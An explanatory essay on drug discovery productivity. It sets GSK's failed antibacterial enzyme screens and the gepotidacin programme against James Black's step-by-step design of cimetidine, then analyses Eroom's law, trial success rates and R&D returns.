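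Enzyme screens may even have favoured the wrong compounds. Greasy molecules often bind tightly to proteins, which raised their scores in these screens, but their greasiness could also keep them out of the bacterium. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics* cites later analyses that found a bias towards tight-binding, greasy compounds among the screens' results.

A made-up example shows why a bigger library is a poor remedy. Suppose one compound in 10,000 blocks the enzyme, and one in 100 of those can enter the cell. A screen of 500,000 compounds finds 50 inhibitors, with only about a 40% chance that any of them can enter the cell. A screen of five million finds 500 inhibitors, of which about five can enter the cell, but the assay can't distinguish those five from the rest. Chemists then have ten times as many inhibitors to sort through, and 99% of them are still useless.

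Redesigning inhibitors that failed in later tests on live bacteria was very difficult in practice. Improving leads was much harder for antibacterials than in other areas, even with first-rate chemists, according to So and colleagues. Vallance adds that antibiotics have to reach very high concentrations in the body, so a chemist can't easily raise the dose to make up for poor entry into bacteria without causing toxicity.

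### Resistance to drugs with a single target

Even a compound that gets into the bacteria may stop working within days. Most of the new targets were single enzymes, each encoded by one gene, and one mutation in that gene can stop the compound from binding. Silver (2007) points out in *Multi-targeting by monotherapeutic antibacterials* that the antibiotics that work well on their own act on several enzymes, or on structures that several genes determine. Penicillin and its relatives block a group of enzymes that build the cell wall. Other antibiotics bind to ribosomal RNA, whose gene many bacteria carry in several copies, or attack the cell membrane. Because the membrane isn't the product of any one gene, searching a genome for single essential genes could not have identified it as a target.

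GSK052 showed how quickly resistance to a single-target drug can appear. It blocks an enzyme from the same family as two of the five that had given GSK leads, and it worked very well against Gram-negative bacteria in the laboratory. About one bacterium in 100 million was already resistant, so an infection with 100 million bacteria per millilitre would contain roughly one resistant cell per millilitre before treatment began. In laboratory cultures of about that density, resistant mutants took over within a day. In a Phase II trial in urinary infections, resistance appeared in four of 14 patients after a single day of treatment, and the trial ended in February 2011. Silver comments that the resistance should have been predictable.

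If a bacterium needs two independent mutations to survive a drug with two targets, and each mutation has a frequency of one in 100 million, only one cell in 10^16 has both. At the density above, that is one cell in 100,000 litres.

Doctors still use single-target drugs in combination to treat tuberculosis, and use others on the skin or for bladder infections. But a company that wanted an antibiotic to be used alone for serious infections needed to know how easily bacteria would become resistant to it, which neither the test for essential genes nor the enzyme screen measured.

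### Libraries built for human targets

The compounds were poorly suited to the task. Companies had built their collections over decades of work on human diseases, and So and colleagues think this bias towards mammalian targets may explain why so few of the compounds worked on bacteria. *Antibacterial Discovery* calls the belief that such libraries held antibiotic-like material "the fatal assumption". Antibiotics are often heavier and more complex than other drugs, and most come from microbes.

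According to So and colleagues, the promising library compounds complied with the rule of five, but *Antibacterial Discovery* claims that most of the compounds failed it. Whichever is right, the rule was a poor guide because it doesn't cover entry into bacteria.

David Pompliano, who helped write up the GSK screens, had moved to Merck by 2007 and that year gave a conference talk called *Antibacterial discovery: It's not about the target*. Pompliano concluded that broad searches for new targets were "no longer merited" and recommended looking for new chemical structures that act on targets already known to work. Some of the new targets had also been unreliable, because a gene essential in one strain of bacterium was not always essential in others.

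Repeating the screens helped so little because only the enzyme changed. All 67 enzyme screens used the same kind of library, and none accounted for whether compounds could enter bacteria or whether bacteria would become resistant. A compound that failed for one of these reasons against the first enzyme would probably fail for the same reason against the fiftieth. Silver argues that companies wrongly believed they had looked at too few targets and tested too few samples, so they turned to genomics, robotic screening and combinatorial chemistry "without analysis of the reasons for the decline".

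Returning to natural products was also difficult, because the same compounds keep turning up. If soil microbes made 100 equally common antibiotics and each sample contained one, the first 100 samples would reveal about 63 of them, but once the other 99 were known, finding the last one would take another 100 samples on average. Some real antibiotics are far rarer than others, so finding the remaining ones takes much longer. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics* estimates that finding one new antibacterial natural product now requires screening about ten million new bacterial species.

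### Screening on live bacteria

A whole-cell screen avoids the problem of entry, because a compound that can't get into the bacterium doesn't kill it. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation, tried this with better-chosen compounds, and Blasco, Jang and colleagues reported the results in 2024. Three Japanese drug companies contributed 48,015 compounds from their libraries. Of these, 38,415 were chosen using recent rules about which molecules can enter a Gram-negative cell and stay there. The team tested each compound in 384-well plates against drug-resistant strains of *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which cause two of the most difficult hospital infections to treat.

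Two hits survived confirmation, but neither was good enough to become a lead. Rex and Bradford see this as an example of a problem familiar to the field, that it is fairly easy to find compounds that kill bacteria but very hard to find ones that could also be drugs. A test on bacteria alone can't distinguish a compound that is selectively toxic to bacteria from one that is toxic to cells in general, such as bleach.

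The result doesn't prove that the selection rules are useless. The screen found no leads among 48,015 compounds, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 16,000, and there was no comparison group of unselected compounds. GARDP kept screening, and by April 2024 it had tested 192,000 compounds and almost 4,000 natural extracts.

GSK has also screened compounds against live bacteria on a much larger scale. *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* (2022) describes a search for drugs against *Shigella*, a Gram-negative bacterium that causes dysentery. The team tested about 1.7 million compounds at a concentration of 10 micromolar, retested the active ones over a range of doses, and kept those with an IC50 below 1 micromolar. It then tested these on two strains from patients in Vietnam, which left 2,269 compounds in seven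 classes. The team finally proposed tebipenem, an existing antibiotic, rather than any of the other compounds it had screened. This met one of the project's aims, which was to find new uses for old drugs.

### Gepotidacin

One new GSK antibiotic, gepotidacin, did come from an "unbiased antibacterial screen" followed by optimization, according to the industry publication Drug Hunter. "Unbiased" presumably means phenotypic. Vallance's slides confirm that the programme was GSK's own and date its start to 1998, but they don't describe the screen. That year falls within the period of the 70 screens, so the first compound may have come from one of the three that used whole cells.

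Gepotidacin blocks gyrase and topoisomerase IV, two enzymes that bacteria need to untwist and untangle their DNA. Since the 1980s, both have been targets of the fluoroquinolones, a widely used family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. Osheroff (2026), in *Gyrase and Topoisomerase IV as Antibacterial Targets for Gepotidacin and Zoliflodacin*, writes that the fluoroquinolones' success had for many years discouraged researchers from looking for other drugs against these enzymes. A company that picked targets from a list might well have passed over both. Testing compounds on whole bacteria didn't require choosing a target, and any compound that passed could already get into at least one kind of cell.

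Gepotidacin also binds to the enzymes differently from the fluoroquinolones, which affects resistance. Fluoroquinolones usually act much more on one of the two enzymes than on the other, so a single mutation can let a bacterium survive treatment and acquire further mutations. Gepotidacin acts about equally on both. *Interactions between Gepotidacin and Escherichia coli Gyrase and Topoisomerase IV* describes how researchers altered the parts of each enzyme that touch the drug and measured the effect on living *E. coli*. Osheroff, whose laboratory has studied the drug for GSK, concludes from this and similar work that bacteria need mutations in both enzymes at once to become less susceptible. A whole-cell screen doesn't select for this property, since a compound with one target can initially kill bacteria just as well. GSK's choice of test helps explain why gepotidacin can enter bacteria, but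 the drug's resistance profile was partly luck.

The screen was also only a small part of the work. The chemists spent years overcoming the risks that the first compounds in the series posed to the heart and circulation. GSK then dropped three successive compounds that had looked excellent against bacteria and in early safety tests, because of further risks including damage to DNA, the liver, the testes and the eyes. The fourth, gepotidacin, passed a three-month toxicity study. US defence and health agencies helped pay for its later development, according to *Efficacy of Intravenously Administered Gepotidacin in Cynomolgus Macaques*.

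In 2014, Vallance described the programme as having delivered only against Gram-positive bacteria, the group without an outer membrane. Yet gepotidacin was later approved for infections caused mainly or entirely by Gram-negative bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 25 March 2025 for uncomplicated urinary tract infections in women and girls aged 12 and over. This was 27 years after the programme began. Researchers had stopped the Phase III trials early because the drug was clearly working. The agency approved it for gonorrhoea on 11 December 2025. Vanderbilt University's *Osheroff lab provides mechanistic data in successful FDA application* (2025) reports that gepotidacin did no worse in the gonorrhoea trial than a combination of two existing antibiotics.

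## Cimetidine, found by making and testing compounds in sequence

The chemists who spent years making gepotidacin safe used design-make-test cycles, a much older method than the screen that gave them their starting point. Before robotic screening, a whole project could run this way. One example is cimetidine, the first effective drug for stomach ulcers, which Smith Kline & French sold as Tagamet. The pharmacologist James Black began the search at the company's English laboratories in 1964, and the drug went on sale in November 1976.

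### From histamine to cimetidine

Ulcers can't heal while the stomach keeps making too much acid. In the early 1960s doctors could treat them with antacids, rest and a bland diet, or by removing part of the stomach. Histamine, which the body also releases in allergic reactions, is one of the substances that make the stomach release acid. The antihistamines of the time stopped histamine from contracting the gut but had no effect on acid.

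Black had seen this pattern before, at his previous company, where he developed the heart drugs called beta-blockers. He had worked from the theory that adrenaline acts on two kinds of receptor (proteins through which cells respond to chemical signals) and that existing drugs blocked only one. He now supposed that histamine had a second receptor too, and set out to block it. He was less sure that this would help patients. Many physiologists thought that another substance, gastrin, controlled acid during normal digestion. In a 2006 recording, Web of Stories' *Comparing the stories of beta blockers and histamine*, Black recalls telling the company that he didn't know whether the idea would work.

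Nobody knew of a compound that blocked the supposed receptor, so the chemists began with histamine itself, a small ring with a short side chain. They attached a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) at each position in turn, and tested the products on guinea-pig gut, on guinea-pig heart muscle and in the stomachs of anaesthetised rats. The most interesting result, described in Black's Nobel lecture, *Drugs from Emasculated Hormones* (1988), came from 4-methylhistamine. It was nearly half as active as histamine on the heart but had almost no effect on the gut, and in rats it released acid without making the stomach contract. A small molecule could therefore act on the second receptor, later named H2, without affecting the first. The compound stimulated the receptor, and Black wanted one that blocked it, but he calls it the "thin gruel which kept us going for 4 years".

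The beta-blockers had come from changing the ring of an adrenaline-like molecule, so the team kept changing histamine's ring. By 1968 it had made about 200 compounds, according to the American Chemical Society's *Tagamet* (1997), and none had blocked histamine.

Guanylhistamine, the compound that rescued the project, was one of the first the chemists had made. It has histamine's ring but a different group at the end of the side chain. In its first test it had made the stomach release acid, as histamine does, so the team had ignored it. By the time Michael Parsons retested it, the pharmacologists were giving each rat a steady infusion of histamine, which kept acid near its maximum, and then adding the test compound. In this new test, guanylhistamine reduced acid by about 5%.

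Guanylhistamine is a partial agonist, meaning it activates the receptor less strongly than histamine does. On its own it causes some acid release, but when histamine is plentiful it displaces histamine from some of the receptors and total acid release falls. In Web of Stories' *Working on histamines at Smith, Kline & French*, Black remembers picking out the compound while going through old structures with Parsons, though he adds, "I fear it's reconstruction". He had nearly missed the lead for the beta-blockers in a similar way, because it looked like a powerful stimulant until his team tried it on a different piece of heart muscle. Testing a bigger batch of compounds in 1964 would probably not have saved the four years, because the useful compound counted as a failure in the original test.

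The chemists then made the side chain one carbon longer. This gave a better blocker in rats, but in cats and dogs it stimulated acid secretion almost as strongly as histamine. The group at the end of the chain still carried a positive charge, as histamine's does. The chemists lengthened the chain again and replaced the charged group with a neutral one, a thiourea. The result, burimamide, blocked H2 receptors and didn't activate them in any of the team's tests. Getting from guanylhistamine to burimamide took two years. Burimamide showed that a compound could block the receptor without the charge, and it worked in human volunteers, but it was weak and poorly absorbed when taken by mouth.

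Robin Ganellin, one of the chemists, traced burimamide's weakness to its ring. The new side chain had altered the ring's electrons, so about 40% of burimamide's rings carried a charge in the body, compared with about 3% of histamine's, according to a teaching handout, Mustansiriyah University's *Rational Design of Cimetidine* (2018). The chemists put a sulphur atom into the chain to draw electrons away from the ring, and added a methyl group at the position that had made 4-methylhistamine selective. The resulting drug, metiamide, was ten times as potent as burimamide and worked when taken by mouth.

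In trials that began in 1973, metiamide healed ulcers within three weeks, but it also caused agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The team had foreseen this possibility and had prepared cimetidine, a similar compound without the thiourea. *Histamine Receptors and Peptic Ulcer Disease* (Black and Wyllie, 1976) reports that the two drugs were similarly active but differed importantly in toxicity. Cimetidine became the world's best-selling prescription drug within ten years of its launch.

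The chemists must have made more than 200 compounds in all, since that count stops in 1968. But even 2,000 would fit on two 1,536-well plates, which a screening line of the late 1990s could process in a few minutes.

### What a test in a living animal measures

Jack Scannell, who led the 2012 analysis that named Eroom's law, thinks the animal tests gave the method much of its strength. His co-author Brian Warrington had worked with Black on these drugs in the early 1970s. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that Black's team did some of its optimization in live animals, where it could measure acid, drug levels and side effects at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but he calls it "remarkably informative".

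Before a swallowed compound can reduce acid, it has to dissolve, cross the gut wall, survive the liver, reach the stomach lining through the blood and block the receptors there. Measuring acid output in an animal tests all these steps at once, and if the animal becomes ill, that warns chemists that the compound may be unsafe. Suppose a chemical change doubles how tightly a compound binds its target but halves the amount that reaches the stomach. A test on the isolated target would show a twofold improvement, but the animal's acid output would hardly change. Chemists who rely on the isolated test can keep improving the binding while the compound becomes worse as a drug. According to Scannell, this often happened in the early days of target-based discovery, and by the time the compounds reached more realistic tests, chemists could no longer fix them.

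The animal tests also had gaps. In the main screening test, the pharmacologists injected the compound into a vein, so they needed separate experiments to measure absorption from the gut. Results from a single species could mislead them, as with the compound that blocked acid secretion in rats but stimulated it in cats and dogs. Metiamide had already reached patients when its effect on white blood cells ended its development.

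But the rat tests did measure stomach acid, which doctors wanted to reduce. Metiamide suppressed acid in human volunteers much as it had in animals. The first patient to take such a drug for long was a young man whose stomach made far too much acid. His ulcers had partly healed within three weeks.

### Fixed libraries and the size of chemical space

A robot can test only compounds that somebody has already made. Chemistry World dates the first synthesis of cimetidine to 1972, so no compound library could have contained it when the project began.

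Scannell and colleagues made a general version of this argument in 2012. A large company's library holds about a million compounds, but most are variations on shared cores, so they belong to perhaps a thousand basic types. Chemical space, the collection of all molecules that could in principle be made, is estimated to contain between 10^26 and 10^62 types. These estimates are very rough, but the argument works with any of them. Even on the lowest, the library covers one type in 10^23, and a library with a thousand times as many types would cover one in 10^20.

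A screen can do no better than the best compound in its library. That compound is likely to be a local optimum, better than similar compounds but worse than compounds of types the library lacks.

Chemists who use test results to decide what to make next can reach molecules that were not in the original library. Suppose a chemist makes 30 variants of a molecule, keeps the best one, makes 30 variants of that, and continues for 18 rounds. The chemist makes only 540 compounds, but different choices could have led to as many as 30^18, or about 10^26, final molecules.

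The distance is useful only if the results lead in a good direction. For four years Black's team had very little to guide its next change, because nearly all its ring compounds showed no blocking activity. During that time the project worked much like a small, very slow screen.

### A molecule with 20 features

Black's project tested fewer compounds at once than a robotic screen does, and it used the results differently. A toy example separates these two differences. Suppose a molecule has 20 features, each either present or absent. For each feature, one setting is right, and the molecule's score is the number of right settings. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible molecules. A random one has ten right settings on average, and the best of 1,000 random ones has about 17.

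A chemist could instead choose any molecule as a baseline and make 20 others, each with a different feature switched. In each comparison with the baseline, the molecule that scores higher has the right setting of the switched feature. After these 21 tests, the chemist knows the right setting of all 20 features and can make the perfect molecule. No test depends on the result of another, so a robot can run all 21 in one batch.

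The 1,000 random molecules contain the same information. Each feature is present in about 500 of them and absent from the rest, and the average scores of the two groups should differ by one point, with a typical chance error of about 0.14. Comparing the groups for each feature would reveal all 20 right settings. A company that keeps only the top scorer ends up with 17 right settings because it throws away the other 999 results, not because it ran the tests in parallel.

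This works because each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. In reality, one feature's effect often depends on the others. Adding a methyl group to histamine's ring didn't produce a blocker, but the same group helped to make metiamide after the chemists changed the side chain. Drugs can also interact this way. When Black's team gave volunteers histamine, their skin flushed even after an ordinary antihistamine, and in animals burimamide alone didn't prevent the widening of blood vessels that causes flushing. Given together, the two drugs stopped it completely, because the blood vessels have both kinds of receptor.

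Testing changes one at a time can miss such effects. The chemist needs 211 molecules to check every pair of changes as well, 1,351 to add every set of three, and all million to check every combination.

In an extreme case, the features form a chain in an order the chemist doesn't know, and each one has an effect only if all the earlier ones are right. The 15th feature then matters only in molecules that have the first 14 right, about one random molecule in 16,000. A batch of 1,000 probably contains none, in which case no analysis of it could reveal the right setting for the 15th feature.

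The chemist solves the problem by switching each feature of a random baseline, keeping the one change that raises the score, and repeating this on the improved molecule. A random baseline has about ten wrong settings, so this takes about ten rounds.

| Strategy | Molecules tested | Rounds of testing | Score if effects add up | Score if features form a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of a random batch | 1,000 | 1 | about 17 | about 10 |
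| Test a baseline and 20 single changes, then combine the improvements | 21 | 1 | 20 | about 3 |
| Repeat the single changes on each improved molecule | about 115 in a chain | about 10 in a chain | 20, after one round | 20 |

In the chain, one round of single changes does much worse than the random batch, and the method does better only over repeated rounds. Most real molecules presumably fall between the two cases. Bigger batches can reduce the number of rounds by testing more combinations in each, but the number of compounds needed rises steeply with the number of features that interact.

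According to Mustansiriyah University's handout, when Black's chemists changed one property of a molecule, they tried to keep the others the same so that they could tell why a compound had improved.

### Forgotten failures and the need for a starting point

We can't tell from cimetidine how often serial searches succeed. GSK disclosed all 70 of its antibacterial screens, including the 65 that gave no lead, but nobody seems to have made a similar tally of the serial projects of the 1960s. People remember the ones that produced famous drugs. Black said in an interview, Nobel Prize's *Sir James W. Black*, that he was well known by accident, because his drugs had made a lot of money. The American Chemical Society credits William Duncan, the research director, with supporting Black's project when the company seemed likely to close it. If it had ended early in 1968, it would have produced no lead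 after four years and 200 compounds, and would probably have been forgotten.

Black's target was also favourable. Scannell points out that pharmacologists in the 1960s inferred that receptors existed from how tissues responded to chemicals, so a receptor was almost by definition something a small molecule could affect. Black knew this about H2 from 4-methylhistamine years before he had a blocker. GSK chose its bacterial enzymes from genome data, which didn't show whether a small molecule could affect them. Some of the difference between Black's success and GSK's failures may therefore come from the targets rather than the search method.

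Serial search can get stuck at a local optimum too. The company Astra began searching for an acid-reducing drug in the late 1960s and launched omeprazole in 1989. The 2026 review *Beyond acid suppression* reports that omeprazole soon proved more effective than the H2 blockers because it suppresses acid for longer. Omeprazole blocks the pump that releases acid into the stomach, so chemists improving H2 blockers one step at a time were unlikely to find it.

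The method also needs a molecule to start from. Black had histamine, which already fitted the receptor, and he had started the beta-blockers from a relative of adrenaline. Many targets have no convenient natural molecule to modify, but a screen can supply a starting point, as it did for sorafenib. A screen can also shorten the work that follows. In the chain example, a chemist who starts from the best of 1,000 random molecules already has about ten features right and needs five or six more rounds instead of ten. If each round takes months and each test costs a dollar, the screen is well worth its price.

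## The drug industry's output per dollar, 1950 to 2026

If screens often spared chemists several rounds of work, the savings should eventually appear in the drug industry's totals. The usual measure is output per dollar, which had fallen for 60 years when Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012. The name spells "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip.

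### How Scannell's team calculated the ratio

The measure is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in a year per billion inflation-adjusted dollars that the industry spent on research and development (R&D). It counts new small molecules and new biologics (drugs made by living cells, such as antibodies), but not new versions of old drugs. The spending is the industry's total, so it includes money spent on failures.

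The ratio halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, according to the 2012 paper, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises. The paper put the total fall at around 80-fold, while Scannell's later OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, calls it roughly a hundredfold. Halving every nine years for 60 years gives a fall of about 102-fold (2^(60/9)), and an 80-fold fall means halving every nine and a half years, so the figures agree about as well as such rough data allow.

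Yearly drug approvals stayed between about 20 and 30 until around 2010, so nearly all of the fall in output per dollar came from spending, which must have grown by about 8% a year after inflation.

Most of the money for a drug approved in 2010 was spent years earlier, so Scannell's team tried several delays between spending and approval as well as dividing approvals by the same year's spending. The slope was much the same. If spending grows by 8% a year, each year's spending is about 2.2 times that of ten years earlier. A ten-year delay therefore multiplies every point on the chart by about 2.2, which raises the line without changing its slope.

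Adjusting for inflation is cruder, because the pay of scientists and doctors tends to rise faster than prices. If their pay rose 2% a year faster, that alone would explain a 3.3-fold fall in output per dollar over 60 years, and a fall of at least 24-fold would remain.

Counting approvals gives every new drug equal weight. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists orforglipron, an obesity drug with tens of millions of potential users, alongside copper histidinate, a treatment for Menkes disease, a rare inherited disorder. It also includes three imaging agents, which are not treatments. Approval standards have changed too. Before 1962 an American company did not have to prove that a new drug worked, so an approval in 1955 represented much less evidence than one today.

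Output per dollar rose briefly in the late 1990s. The FDA approved 53 new molecules in 1996, about twice the usual number. A 1992 law had let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, who then cleared a backlog of applications. Several HIV drugs also passed through trials and review unusually quickly. Screening robots were spreading at the same time, but they can't have caused the rise because a drug took about 14 years to get from target to approval. A drug from a 1993 screen would have reached patients around 2007.

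### Four proposed causes

Scannell's team called its first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' songs, and those songs were free and nobody ever tired of them. Drug companies face a similar problem because a drug works as well after its patent expires as before, and its price often falls by about 90%. Generics, the cheap copies, made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and, according to Scannell, now make up more than 90%.

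Effective older drugs also make trials larger. Suppose 30% of patients recover on a placebo and 60% on a new drug. A trial with about 40 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Once that drug is a cheap generic, a company whose successor drug helps 65% of patients needs nearly 1,500 in each group for the same chance of showing that it works better than the generic.

The second cause is stricter regulation. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 American law required proof of efficacy. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely dropped old ones. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what society expects. He also said that most people wouldn't want to return to the way researchers treated patients in 1950.

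The third cause is a habit of responding to problems with more money and staff. Companies could afford to do this because the industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, and returns on research stayed high until about 2000. This habit can lower output per dollar even if nobody becomes worse at research, because companies will pay for projects with a smaller chance of success when a successful drug earns more. Scannell sees this today in cancer, where high American prices have drawn in so much capital that many drug candidates are aimed at the same few targets.

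The fourth cause Scannell's team proposed was that the industry had overestimated how much molecular biology and the brute-force testing of large libraries would improve the odds that a molecule would be safe and effective in people. Scannell still thinks all four causes are broadly right for 1950 to 2010, but he would now describe the fourth differently, giving more weight to how well laboratory tests predict results in patients.

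Nobody has established how much of the fall each cause explains, and the causes overlap. A company might run a larger trial because a regulator demands it, because a generic is hard to beat, or because the company has money to spend.

### The argument over low-hanging fruit

Scannell's team considered competition from old drugs more important than the simpler explanation many people prefer, that earlier researchers found the easy drugs and left the hard ones. In the team's view, existing drugs reduce the value of those not yet discovered. A blood-pressure drug as good as those of the 1970s might be no harder to discover now, but few health systems would pay a high price for it. The FDA did approve a new blood-pressure drug, baxdrostat, in May 2026, for use alongside others.

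In his OECD essay, Scannell adds that chemists are in no danger of running out of compounds to make and that many possible targets remain unused. Old discoveries can look easier in hindsight than they were. James Black's team, for example, worked for four years before it found a lead for its ulcer drugs.

The economists Fabio Pammolli, Laura Magazzini and Massimo Riccaboni offer evidence that the remaining problems are harder. *Is There a Productivity Crisis* (Riccaboni 2012) presents their work on the causes of the slowdown. They used records of more than 28,000 compounds under study since 1990, according to the National Pharmaceutical Council's *The Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D*. They found that as productivity fell, companies were concentrating their spending in areas with a high risk of failure, such as diseases without good treatments and biological mechanisms that no drug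 had yet used.

A defender of the low-hanging-fruit explanation can also reply that a long list of unused targets may contain few good ones, as GSK's antibacterial screens suggest.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Scannell's essay lists the exhaustion of opportunities, including untreated diseases, as one of two broad explanations for the decline. It argues that cheap generics push companies out of fields where research used to succeed and into those where it has always done badly, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. The two sides still disagree about whether companies left the easier fields because few good drugs remained to be found or because new drugs would have sold poorly against generics. This matters for screening because a wider search might help in a field where good molecules are scarce, but it can't do much about competition from cheap generics that already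 work.

### Inferring the effect of screening from the curve

The decline began about 40 years before drug companies invested heavily in robotic screening, so screening didn't start it. The rate of decline also didn't visibly change when companies began using the robots. Scannell's team found fairly similar rates in different ten-year periods.

Screening may have helped even though output per dollar kept falling, because nobody knows how far it would have fallen without screening. Between 1990 and 2010, output per dollar halved every nine years, a fall of about 4.7-fold. If screening doubled output per dollar over those years, the fall without it would have been 9.3-fold, so other conditions must have been getting worse faster than before. That is possible, since generics were spreading quickly and trials were growing.

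A much larger benefit is hard to believe. If screening had multiplied output per dollar by ten, about as much as it cut the cost of testing a library, the other causes would have had to reduce output per dollar 47-fold in 20 years, halving it every 3.6 years. Their effect would also have had to begin just as the robots arrived and cancel the robots' benefit almost exactly.

Some useful improvements would barely show on this curve, because it covers a hundredfold fall. If discovery and animal testing had been free and the quality of candidates had stayed the same, output per dollar would have risen by a factor of only about 1.5. That would cut the cost of each drug by a third, but it would offset only five years of decline, since output per dollar halves every nine years.

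Many tools besides screening also improved. DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography (which reveals the shapes of proteins) and computer-aided design all became far cheaper or more powerful over the same decades. Either the tools' combined effect on approvals was modest, or the obstacles grew by about as much as the tools improved.

### Trial success rates

Success rates in human trials are a more direct test. They don't depend on what research costs, and they should have risen if screening was sending better candidates into trials.

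*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined published figures going back to 1963 and found that the share of drugs entering Phase I that never reached the market had stayed between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s. The share peaked in the 2000s and 2010s, when drugs from the first big screens would have been in trials. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and others work for companies that develop alternatives to it, which is a reason for caution about how far they blame animal tests for the failures. These ties matter less for the failure rates, which come from other people's studies and fit the success rates of roughly 10% to 14% that other research has found for recent decades.

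In *The endless frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) followed about 50,000 projects, each pairing one compound with one disease, and counted a stage as a success if the project reached the next one within four years. Failure rates rose after the 1990s, then fell for stages that began between 2010 and 2013, but remained above 1990s levels. The fall was significant in every phase except Phase III.

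Success rates could have fallen even if drug candidates got better. This could have happened if companies moved from high blood pressure to Alzheimer's disease, if regulators became stricter, or if new drugs had to compete with better existing ones. But if screening improved candidates, the improvement was too small to outweigh these changes.

Rising failure rates in trials also explain only a small part of Eroom's law. Output per dollar depends on how many candidates companies bring to trials for each dollar and on what share of them succeed. Halving every nine years from 1963 to 2010 amounts to a 37-fold fall. Even if the success rate fell from 20% to 9%, the top and bottom of Filipova's range, that would account for a factor of only 2.2. The remaining factor of about 17 is the rise in R&D spending per candidate entering trials, which happened while making and testing compounds became far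 cheaper.

Much of the extra money went to clinical trials. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the biotechnology company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor, repeats these figures and concludes that the rising cost of trials is the main driver of the decline in output per dollar. It also cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which found that work before human trials makes up only 7% of the out-of-pocket cost of a new drug. That share is much lower than in the breakdown by Steven Paul and colleagues, largely because the report's figure leaves out failed projects, and most discovery projects fail.

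Better candidates would still have saved a great deal of this money, but that is where the record gives the least sign of improvement.

### Why the fall stopped around 2010

If output per dollar had kept halving at the same rate after 2010, it would now be about 3.4 times lower than it was then. Scannell told Lubroth that it has instead "bumped around flat". Approvals have roughly doubled from their old level of 20 to 30 a year, so spending must have roughly doubled too.

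The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*) and 46 in 2025 (FDA, 2025, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*). It had approved another 46 by 9 October 2026, a pace of about 60 for the full year.

In 2020, Michael Ringel and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, analysed the change. Drawing on their work, Scannell offers genetics as an explanation. Researchers can now identify patients whose illness has a simple genetic cause and build laboratory tests around that cause. These tests predict results in people better than most others do. But the method works mainly for rare diseases, and the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen. In 2025, 25 of the 46 new drugs had orphan designation, a status that the FDA gives to treatments for rare diseases. Weighting each drug by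 the number of people it could help might therefore make the trend look worse than the flat line, though measuring health gained per patient might make it look better, since some of these patients had no treatment before.

Pammolli and colleagues found that companies had also become quicker to stop projects that were going to fail, which saves money even if no more projects succeed. The fall in early-stage failure rates was significant mainly in the group of drugs that includes cancer treatments.

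Lighter demands for evidence may have helped too. The average approval rested on 3.41 trials in 2016 and 1.39 in 2024, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, and 69% of the 2024 approvals rested on a single trial each. These figures begin six years after output per dollar stopped falling, so they can't explain why it stopped, but fewer trials per drug would help keep it from falling again. They also suggest that regulators can relax their demands as well as tighten them.

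Screening in the 1990s may have contributed to the levelling after a delay, since a drug that takes 14 years to develop and began with a screen in 1996 would arrive in 2010. Pammolli and colleagues mention a similar idea about the genome research of that period, that its benefits took a long time to arrive. But two of the other likely contributors, genetic evidence and the growth of biologics, didn't depend on large compound libraries. Genetic evidence makes a drug's mechanism two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. Biologics have roughly twice the success rate of small molecules. Small molecules fell from 72% of Phase I trials in 2016 to 60% in 2023 and were at 62% in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

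Output per dollar shows little sign yet of a sustained recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023. It reports that efficiency had stabilised but that candidates were still failing too often in late trials. According to IQVIA (2026), clinical development in 2025 took as long from start to finish as at any time in the past decade, while success rates held steady.

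### Cost per drug and return on research

Published estimates of the cost of one new drug run from $161 million to $4.54 billion, depending on what they include. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* gives more than $3.5 billion. The consultancy Deloitte calculates a figure each year for a group of large companies, currently 20, and also estimates the return they can expect on their research. The return is an annual rate, like the interest on a savings account, and it depends on forecasts of sales. These are the latest results from Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*:

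| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per drug, including failures | $2.23 billion | $2.67 billion |
| Expected return on research | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Expected return without GLP-1 drugs | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Forecast peak yearly sales per drug | $510 million | $598 million |
| Forecast peak yearly sales without GLP-1 drugs | $370 million | $353 million |

GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity, account for all the improvement in 2025. Without them, both returns and expected sales fell. The average return was 1.2% in 2022, so a single year's figure is a poor guide to the trend. Scannell thinks returns in recent years were probably below the cost of capital, which means investors could have earned more elsewhere at similar risk.

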